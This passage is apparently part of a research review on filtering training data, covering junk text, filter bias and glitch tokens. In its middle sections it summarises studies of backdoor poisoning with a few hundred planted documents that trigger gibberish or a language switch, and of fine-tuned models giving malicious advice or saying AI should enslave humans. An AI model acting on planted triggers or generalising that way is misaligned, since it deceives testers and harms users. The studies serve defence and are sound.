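To explain the difference between small and large models, Mohri and colleagues use a much simpler learner, which predicts an output vector Y by multiplying an input vector X by a matrix of limited rank r. The rank is the number of independent patterns that the matrix can hold, and it stands in for the size of a model. The data mix k tasks. Task i turns up with probability pᵢ and has one pattern of its own, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so the learner can tell from the input which task it faces. The lowest possible error is

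σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the strength of the patterns in the mixed data, from strongest to weakest. The learner keeps the r strongest and loses the rest. Once r is at least the number of tasks, only the noise is left.

Suppose that 70% of a corpus is junk with a regular pattern, 20% is encyclopaedia text and 10% is birdwatching forums. If the three patterns are unrelated and equally strong within their own text, each σ² is proportional to the task's share of the corpus, and the learner keeps the following:

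| Rank | Trained on everything | Trained after removing the junk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Junk | Encyclopaedia |
| 2 | Junk, encyclopaedia | Encyclopaedia, forums |
| 3 | Junk, encyclopaedia, forums | Encyclopaedia, forums |

Removing the junk frees room for something useful at rank 1 or 2 but makes no difference at rank 3. The table is also relevant to rare examples, because a small model loses the rarest pattern first. An accurate junk filter can help such a model learn the birdwatching forums. A filter that deletes the forums as outliers removes text the small model would not have learned anyway, and it also prevents the large model from learning that text.

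As Mohri and colleagues say, this explanation came after the fact, and it assumes unlimited data. It shows why junk can become harmless to a large model, but not why shuffled pages would improve one.

The assumption that inputs never overlap also fails in some places, such as the first token of a document, where a model cannot tell whether the rest will be shuffled. The 330-million-parameter model trained with shuffled pages had a lower loss than the other model on whole documents, but not on the first token. Mohri and colleagues doubt that this matters, because most uses of a language model involve more than a few tokens.

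### Text that contradicts the facts

A model can easily ignore junk that it can recognise. A page that looks like an ordinary encyclopaedia article but gives Copenhagen as the capital of France is harder to ignore, because nothing in its form marks it as unreliable. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough such pages would teach a model of any size the wrong answer.

They analyse this with a model that answers a question by a vote among similar training examples. Let P be the share of the vote that goes to the right answer before filtering. Let c be the share of the right examples that the filter keeps, and w the share of the wrong ones. The filter then improves the loss on that question by

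−log(P + (1 − P)·w/c)

Suppose 90% of the relevant pages give the correct answer, Paris. A filter that keeps half of the correct pages and a tenth of the wrong ones improves the loss by 0.08. If it keeps half of each, the loss doesn't change. If it keeps only 2% of the correct pages and half of the wrong ones, perhaps because the correct pages were short and badly formatted, the loss gets worse by 1.22. When only half of the pages are correct before filtering, the first filter improves the loss by 0.51. Filtering therefore helps most when errors are common and the filter can detect them, but a very strict filter is risky because it may leave almost no pages on the subject.

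Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for keywords from questions in MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, and had a language model judge whether the pages supported or contradicted the correct answers. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one in all four subjects they examined. Medical genetics averaged 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones, and world religions averaged 5.89 and none. They describe the study as very brief. Few people write false pages about genetics terms, so the ratio could be much worse for medical rumours or disputed political events. The search also didn't cover toxic text or pages planted to change a model's behaviour.

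### The projected crossover

Because 670 million tokens is a tiny sample, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using only the RefinedWeb filter. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text began to give better results than filtered text after about one pass over the smallest sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion. Larger models reached this point in fewer passes. A model with 80 million parameters never reached it on the largest sample.

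Mohri and colleagues then extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly 6 × tokens × parameters. They fitted one curve assuming that developers train on 600 tokens per parameter and another assuming four passes over the data. In both, the crossover falls near 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that current frontier training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 2,000 times fewer, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

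The agreement between the two curves is less reassuring than it looks. By the same formula, 10³⁰ operations could mean two very different training runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, a model of about 17 trillion parameters would train on the whole web about 40 times, while at four passes the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. The largest sample in the experiments was also 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. With extreme repetition, the loss sometimes started to rise again, and Mohri and colleagues warn that the crossover may never happen in that case.

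They also list changes that could move the crossover. They used no mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network handles each token, and no training after pretraining. Their collection ends before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text. High-quality synthetic text would add to the good data, which would delay the crossover, or prevent it if unfiltered text mainly works as regularisation.

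### Filtering with today's computing

All of this leaves a strong case for filtering in practice, and Mohri and colleagues accept it where computing is scarce. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFiltering*, grouped web documents into a tree of clusters and asked a large language model to grade up to 100 samples from a cluster. They kept clusters with high grades, discarded those with low grades and split the rest into smaller ones. Models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, each trained on 172 billion tokens, scored 1–5% higher on eight benchmarks than models trained on a random selection. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40% would rise to between 40.4% and 42%. (One of their three source collections holds only 173 billion tokens, which leaves a filter almost nothing to remove.)

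Filtering has also helped in languages with much less text than English. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) continued training an existing 7-billion-parameter model on Romanian web pages. Training on pages that a classifier rated as educational gave better results on three translated benchmarks than training on the same number of tokens from unfiltered pages. The filter left only 6.4 billion tokens, which is too few to train a large model from scratch, and it changed the mix of topics.

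The most thorough of these studies, *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026), filtered 496 million German web documents down to the 5% that were coherent, informative and educational, about 28 billion tokens. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, which meant 3.6 passes through the filtered set or a random selection with no repeats. Models with 350 million parameters had an average benchmark score of 39.2 when trained on the filtered set and 34.4 when trained on the random selection. The gap was slightly wider with 1 billion parameters.

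When Aynetdinov and colleagues doubled the smaller model's training budget, so that it went through the filtered text seven times, it stayed ahead of a model that was still training on new text. A model that started on the random text and switched to the filtered set halfway came close but never caught up. Niklas Muennighoff and others had earlier found that repeated text starts to lose value after about four passes. Aynetdinov and colleagues argue that good text can be repeated more times before it loses value, and their 1-billion-parameter model gained more than twice as much from the extra passes as the smaller one did.

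*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset gave better results than one pass over an unfiltered dataset ten times as large.

The German study covers different conditions from the work of Mohri and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. The table compares the language-model experiments by how many times the training run could have covered the unfiltered pool.

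| Experiment | Model parameters | Pool before filtering (tokens) | Training tokens | Passes over the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues, largest pool | 4 billion | 4.1 trillion | 172 billion | 0.04 | Filter better |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | 350 million | about 385 billion | 200 billion | 0.5 | Filter better |
| Marion and colleagues | 124 million | 7.6 billion | 33 billion | 4.4 | Filter better |
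| Mohri and colleagues | 1 billion | 10 billion | about 100 billion | about 10 | Unfiltered text draws level |

The German models' training budget was too small to cover all the available text even once, so selecting pages at random left out good ones. According to Mohri and colleagues' curves, unfiltered text from a pool of that size would give better results only with a far larger model and many passes over the data. The filter's advantage in the first three rows is therefore what those curves would predict.

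The experiments in the first three rows also started from web text that had already gone through language detection or rule-based cleaning, so they show only that a further, stricter filter helps. Only Mohri and colleagues trained on text with no filter at all.

The filter's quality matters as much as its strictness. In the German study, a publicly available filtered set of 21 billion tokens scored 33.1, lower than the random selection, even though the model had read it almost five times. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that graded its documents. A better filter may also keep more text. *FLUX*, a 2026 paper on preparing web text, reports that its method kept 192 billion tokens where FineWeb, another widely used pipeline, kept 170 billion. In its tests, 3-billion-parameter models trained on 60 billion tokens scored 32.1% on MMLU with *FLUX* data, 32.0% with the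 DCLM method and 29.9% with FineWeb. Guessing would score 25%, and the gap between the top two is too small to mean much, but the larger *FLUX* dataset did at least as well as the others.

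## Whether unwanted data change how a large model behaves

Most of the pretraining studies in the last section judged models by average loss or benchmark scores. Neither measure would reveal a small group of examples that changes what a model does in one unusual situation. Suppose 420,000 of a model's 260 billion training tokens teach it something false, which adds 10 to its loss, an enormous amount, on every token of similar text. If such text is equally rare in the test data, the average loss rises by only about 0.00002. Researchers have to look at a model's outputs to find out whether a few odd examples cause false ones.

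### Planted documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. They aimed to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. They chose a behaviour that is easy to measure, which was writing gibberish after the phrase.

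The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attack on the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

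The planted documents are consistent with one another, so they affect a model more than the random strings in Mohri and colleagues' experiments do. The planted gibberish was also random, but every document linked it to the same phrase, so the documents all pushed the model's parameters in a similar direction. Adding clean text does little to weaken the link, probably because that text doesn't contain the phrase. In Mohri and colleagues' voting model, the planted documents would hold all the votes on what follows the phrase, however large the rest of the corpus.

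Souly and colleagues also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a particular phrase. The model stayed in English when the phrase was absent, even if the input contained a similar one, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it. When they fine-tuned a model (gave it a short further round of training on chosen examples), the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters, so applying the near-constant number to the much larger models that companies now deploy is an extrapolation.

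### What an outlier filter can guarantee

Outlier removal can miss poison that an attacker has made to look ordinary, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage could get past a filter in the worst case. Their defender deletes every point that lies too far from the centre of its class and trains a linear classifier on the rest. Their attacker knows the filter and adds poisoned points equal to a fraction ε of the clean data. For any fixed classifier θ, the loss of the defender's classifier on clean data is at most

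(average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point the filter accepts)

This limit holds because training minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned points. The trained classifier's total can't be higher than θ's, which is at most the expression above. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean points alone can't exceed the total. If θ has an average clean loss of 0.10 and a loss of 2 on the worst point the filter accepts, 3% poison gives a limit of 0.16. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest limit.

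The guarantee was useful for two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish. Even with 30% poison, none of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%, and the guaranteed limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The centres of the positive and negative reviews are close together, and the reviews have many irrelevant features, so an attacker can do a lot of damage with examples that the filter accepts.

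These results assume that the filter knows the true centre of each class. A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. Even then, Steinhardt and colleagues could guarantee good results on the image datasets for up to 5% poison. At 30%, the attacker could pull the centres towards the poisoned points, and the error on 1s and 7s reached 40%.

The guarantee also assumes that deleting the outliers among the clean data barely changes the model, so it doesn't account for the loss of useful rare examples. It covers only attacks that raise the overall error, which excludes backdoors because they barely affect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

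### Bad examples in fine-tuning

Unwanted examples can have broader effects in fine-tuning, where they may make up much of the data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for code. Each answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In 20% of its answers it was misaligned, meaning that it gave malicious advice, praised Nazi ideas or wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%.

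The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were striking. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect still needs explaining, because the training examples contained nothing about ruling the world. Models did not show it when the examples contained secure code, or when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that models learn the assistant's apparent intent from the examples and apply it elsewhere.

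In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a toxic persona. Pushing the original model's activity along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing the fine-tuned models' activity the other way suppressed their misalignment. The researchers argue that the bad examples strengthen a character the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

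The fine-tuning data in these experiments were entirely bad, unlike a good dataset with a few outliers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, broad misalignment appeared only once bad examples made up 25% to 75% of the mixture, depending on the subject, though the toxic persona was already active at 5%. About 200 good examples were enough to restore normal answers afterwards. They also found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, so a filter that catches only the absurd examples would keep the slightly more harmful ones. Wrong answers written by people were less harmful, producing broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become somewhat incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

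Diluting the bad examples may hide the problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations, then asked the same eight questions both in ordinary wording and with a request to answer as Python code, like the answers in the bad examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Ordinary wording, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
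|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained in the code format even when only 5% of the training data were insecure code. Training the model on up to 10,000 good conversations after the bad examples did not remove it, which makes the quick recovery after 200 good examples less reassuring. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The result resembles a backdoor, although nobody had chosen a trigger phrase. Dubiński and colleagues expect similar effects wherever a few bad examples end up among many good ones.

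How common the effect is depends on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, with two random seeds and 240 test prompts. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, were consistently misaligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports less aligned answers after insecure-code training in all four models it covers, including Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion parameters. Other data can affect even small models. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which bad medical, financial and sporting advice caused misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

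Larger models were better at ignoring recognisable junk in the pretraining experiments, but here they seem to generalise more widely from consistently bad examples.

Stopping training early may prevent much of the damage. In five of the seven runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues had considered early stopping unpromising because their 32-billion-parameter model was still improving at the task after its behavior had begun to shift. In these comparisons, neither team tested early stopping with questions in the format of the training data, so it is unclear whether it also prevents misalignment that appears only in response to such questions.

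Some training data have unwanted effects even though no individual example contains anything a filter could detect. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) asked a model with a preference for owls to write sequences of numbers. They kept only plain numbers and fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%.

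Misalignment also passed from one model to another through numbers. The numbers came from a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, and the researchers removed 34 with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Cloud and colleagues found that this happens only when the two models start from the same or nearly the same parameters. They prove that if the first model has taken one small training step from there, imitating any of its outputs moves the second model in the same general direction. Developers can prevent this if they know which model wrote the data, but not by filtering sequences based on their content.

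### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Developers often filter insults and hate speech out of pretraining text, expecting a less toxic model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by training 1-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic, including asking for respectful answers. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity, as it writes, away from the direction that represents toxicity.

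The table gives toxicity on one of their two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Request for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic text made the untreated model worse, as the developers who filter it would expect. But every treatment worked better on the model trained on toxic text. Steering worked best when toxic text made up about 10% of the training data, and the benefit shrank above that share.

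Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for those concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. Three concepts spread evenly in a plane have an entanglement of 0.5, because their directions are 120° apart. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along some unrelated concept, which may damage its other abilities. In a tiny network built to test the idea, a concept became less entangled as its share of the data grew. Among the larger models, simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the one trained on 4chan data.

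Steering reduced general ability. Loss on ordinary web text was 2.60 for the untreated clean model and 3.23 for the 10% model under strong steering, which had a toxicity score of 2.6. The comparison at weaker settings is more persuasive because the 10% model did better on both measures. With weak steering, it had a loss of 2.65 and a toxicity of 16.3, while the clean model with medium steering had a loss of 2.72 and a toxicity of 28.3. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning benefited much less from the toxic data, with a toxicity of 37.6 for the 10% model and 39.3 for the clean model. The models were small and the toxic text came from a single forum, so 10% can't be taken as a general recommendation. A developer who releases a model without further treatment should also expect toxic pretraining text to make it more toxic.

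### Stories about misaligned AI

Web text also contains a lot about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to behave like the AI systems described in its training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One version used ordinary text, and another used text filtered with a blocklist to remove discussions of AI, which cut about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more versions used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

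They then asked the models questions that each described a situation, such as designing a successor, and offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written synthetic documents for one set of questions but not the other. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
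|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and the added examples worked just as well on questions that had no documents. Doing both gave about the same result as adding good examples alone. Adding bad examples made a difference only on the matching questions.

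A model picking at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% from ordinary text may show a weak preference more than a learned habit of misbehaving. The models also chose between two written options, and they may act differently with real tools and a real opportunity. The added documents came to billions of tokens, far more than a handful of stories.

The effect lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation that Li and colleagues gave for toxicity, that a bad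 behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. Adding the examples of well-behaved AI lowered average scores on seven ability tests by at most four percentage points.

### Tokens with too few examples

Some strange outputs come from a shortage of examples. Before training a language model, developers build its vocabulary from a sample of text, usually with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from very short pieces and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is large enough. Each vocabulary entry, or token, has its own embedding, which training adjusts as the token appears. If a string was common in the sample but is almost absent from the training text, its embedding barely moves from its random starting point, and the model cannot interpret the token properly.

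The software developer Willison describes a 2023 case in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. When asked to repeat the string "davidjl" with a space in front, GPT-4 wrote "jndl" or "JDL". The string was a single token that probably came from the name of a Reddit user who had posted more than 160,000 times in a forum devoted to counting. Those posts would have made the name common in the sample, but later models were apparently trained on little or none of that forum.

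*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes a method for finding severely under-trained tokens and estimates that they make up 0.1% to 1% of a typical vocabulary. GPT-2 XL had 67 such tokens, and GPT-J, a later model with the same vocabulary but different training text, had 200. The increase suggests a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used for training.

Filtering can create this mismatch when a developer builds the vocabulary from raw text and then deletes the spam and the counting forums. The tokens remain, but most examples of how people use them are gone. In the forum thread *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, one participant estimates that about a third of the Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary are spam and guesses that OpenAI fitted the vocabulary to text from before cleaning. None of these sources reports an experiment that trained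 the same model on filtered and unfiltered text and counted the under-trained tokens in each version.

Rare text can also enter the vocabulary from a single source. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) traced the origins of likely under-trained tokens in models that write code. In StarCoder2, 44% of the suspicious tokens were names of variables or functions, or parts of them, and one long token contained a misspelt piece of placeholder text. In a vocabulary that the researchers built, "PHPFHIR" came from a single project. They changed the method for building the vocabulary so that it joins two pieces only if the pair occurs in enough different projects. Requiring at least 20 projects raised the number of tokens used in new Java code from 19,585 to 20,741, in vocabularies of the same size. This is also a kind of filter, but it removes rare entries from the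 vocabulary and leaves the text in the training data.

The problem persists in current models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". A model that receives this string as one token describes a game about building forts, but if it receives "fort awesome" as separate tokens, it correctly describes a library of icons. Tang and colleagues tested ten models and counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its letters. On average, 14.9% of the vocabulary failed. This test is much broader than the one behind the estimate of 0.1% to 1%, since models often miscount the letters of ordinary words too.

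Tang and colleagues repaired the faults without retraining. For each faulty token, they searched for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string and that the model handles correctly, then substituted it in the input. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens and broke none of the normal ones. Deleting the rule that forms a faulty token worked less well because other words depend on the same rule. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure".

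## What is lost on rare groups, dialects and topics

A filter can raise a model's average score while making the model much worse for a small group of users. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for everyone, and a filter raises this to 91% for 99 users in every 100 but lowers it to 50% for the other one. The average rises to 90.6%, so a developer who looks only at the average will keep the filter.

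Long-tail theory predicts that groups with few training examples could lose the most from filtering, because a model can perform well on them only by memorising those examples. How much they lose depends on how often filters delete their examples and how well the remaining data makes up for the deletions. Researchers have measured deletion rates by auditing published filters. Experiments that deliberately remove a topic give the best evidence on what the remaining data can replace.

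### Whose text the filters delete

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages on which Google trained its T5 models. One cleaning step deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which was compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocompletion. The list includes "sex", so this step would delete a page on how to tell the sex of a snowy owl.

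The word list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of the pages that stayed, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual pages. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

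They also estimated the dialect of each page, using an existing model built from 60 million tweets and census data. The word list deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The list was meant to remove offensive and sexual pages, but when the researchers read a small sample of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither.

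African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents after filtering and, based on the deletion rate, about 0.11% before the word-list filter. So the crawl and the earlier cleaning steps, which included a strict test for English, account for most of the shortage. The word list then removed more than two fifths of the African American English documents that remained. These figures are rough, since a dialect model built from tweets may misclassify web pages.

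OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used a quality filter that compared pages with books, Wikipedia and popular links. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The writers were all amateurs with similar readers, and the researchers could match each school with census data on its area.

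Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for the other factors. Doubling the median home value raised the average score by only 1 percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. But the effects add up. The regression predicts that a school in a county that is 10% rural, where 55% of adults have degrees, would score about 10 points higher than one in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% do, if it also had four times as many students and homes in its area were worth four times as much. These factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

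Subject matter had a larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and each doubling of an article's length added 9 points. Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy received indistinguishable scores. Among English-language exam essays, the score depended far more on the question than on the grade, and essays about advertising scored highest. A low score from this filter is therefore weak evidence that a page contains errors.

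### Ten filters on the same websites

In *AboutMe*, the broadest successor to these two audits, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner. They took the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page, then ran ten published filters on another page from each site. Five of the filters use a model to score page quality, one applies fixed rules about length and repetition, and four detect English.

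For the filters that score pages, the study examined which pages would be removed if a developer deleted the lowest-scoring tenth, and which would remain if the developer kept only the highest-scoring tenth. If a filter treated all topics alike, every cell in this table would be 10%.

| What the filter compares pages with | Topic with the highest deletion rate | Topic most often in the top tenth |
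|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and links from Reddit | Homes, 21% | News, 27% |
| Links from Reddit only | Real estate, 20% | News, 32% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Blogs, 21% | News, 28% |
| Wikipedia | Cleaning services, 22% | Research and universities, 26% |
| English text (the fastText detector) | Women's fashion, 21% | Blogs, 22% |

The blog topic lost the most pages under one filter and kept the most under another. Even two filters built from Wikipedia, a classifier and a perplexity score, ranked the topics differently (rank correlation of 0.38). Lucy and colleagues therefore suggest that some quality filters work largely as topic filters.

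Some occupations lost a much larger share of their pages than any topic did. The filter in the first row deleted 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents', but placed 38% of correspondents' pages in its top tenth. All the model-based quality filters gave slightly lower scores to less prestigious occupations. Some expected gaps did not appear. Most filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations', and a country's scores were not significantly related to the size of its economy. Many of the deleted pages were shops' product listings, which a developer may be right to drop.

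Pages associated with Asia received low scores from several filters. One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to delete a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of the gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a topic about industrial equipment that scored badly everywhere. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores from all four English detectors after controlling for topic and length. Some of these pages contain local names that the detectors misclassify as another language, and others repeat their text in two languages. The true loss is probably larger, because the dataset includes only pages that had passed a looser test for English.

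These audits cover only filters that developers had published by 2023, not newer ones in which a large language model grades the pages, as in the German and tree-of-clusters experiments. The word lists and classifiers above are not a reliable guide to what such a grader would delete.

### Whose pictures the filters delete

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the filter behind DataComp, a widely used benchmark for building datasets of web images and captions. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that gives an image and its caption similar embeddings when they match, and keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. If the filter treats a group like the rest, about 30% of that group's pairs should pass.

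The largest gap is between languages. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 image-caption pairs, and 48% of them passed the CLIP filter. If the filter kept the usual 30% of the whole sample, it kept only about 20% of captions in other languages, and the English share rose from 36% to about 57%. CLIP learned from English captions, so its similarity scores are a poor measure of whether a Thai caption fits its picture, and a low score may reflect an error in the filter rather than in the data.

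Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis service to guess the gender and age of people in the pictures. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. Older women and younger men also had low pass rates. A second method, which compared each face with reference photographs of people who had reported their own gender, gave a smaller gap, with pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women.

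The researchers use the term exclusion amplification for cases in which an already rare group loses a larger share of its data. The term fits their results for gender and language, but fits those for race less well. Images labelled Asian passed the filter least often, but those labelled White, two thirds of the total, passed less often than those labelled Latino or Black. Software guessed all these labels. Some gaps may also come from differences between websites, since images from sites with careful captions will pass more often, whoever is in them.

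Hong and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered pairs, so their audit does not show whether users would notice a difference. *No Filter* (2024) tests trained models. Models trained only on English pairs did worse on images from poorer households and on tests of cultural knowledge than models trained on pairs in any language. Benchmarks such as ImageNet, which mostly show Western scenes, did not reveal this gap, and the English-only models scored higher on them. Training on the worldwide data first and on English pairs afterwards improved cultural knowledge without lowering the benchmark scores.

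### The worst-served class and the worst-served people

For classifiers, reporting accuracy on the worst class alongside the average helps show whether pruning harms some classes more than others. Pruning by a score that ranks the whole dataset at once tends to remove examples unevenly across classes, as Sorscher and colleagues found on ImageNet.

*DRoP* (2024) sets a quota of training images to keep from each class, with larger quotas for the classes on which a first network makes more mistakes. In tests that kept 30%, 50% or 80% of the images, adding these quotas to an existing pruning method gave the best worst-class accuracy at every setting. The quotas worked best with random selection within each class. So random selection with sensible quotas can protect the weakest class better than a score that is good at finding informative images.

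Network size also affects accuracy on the worst class. On one unpruned dataset, a network with 125 million parameters was 4 points more accurate on average than one with 20 million, and almost 10 points more accurate on the worst class. A developer who prunes data to free up compute for a larger network might therefore help the worst class, if the pruning doesn't remove that class's examples.

In tables about people, the groups that matter are usually not the classes the model predicts. In the earlier example, the interquartile rule flags blood-sugar values above 155 in a hospital's records. If a group makes up 5% of the patients and its median value is 155, the rule will flag about half of that group, even though the measurements are correct.

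In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) measured how often common error detectors flagged people of different sex, race and age in five research datasets, and whether automatic cleaning changed the fairness of a model's predictions. Disadvantaged groups did not generally have poorer data, though they sometimes had more missing values. Cleaning seldom lowered accuracy, but it made predictions less fair more often than it made them fairer. The result often depended on the measure of fairness and on how the researchers defined the groups. The broad comparison of cleaning methods by Li, Rao and colleagues in 2019 reported overall performance, so it would not have shown these effects on fairness.

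### How far a loss spreads

If a filter deletes most of the text on one subject, the model might lose only that subject or also get worse at related ones. It might also lose less than expected, because other text teaches some of the same things. Marosi and Antal measured these effects in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (November 2026).

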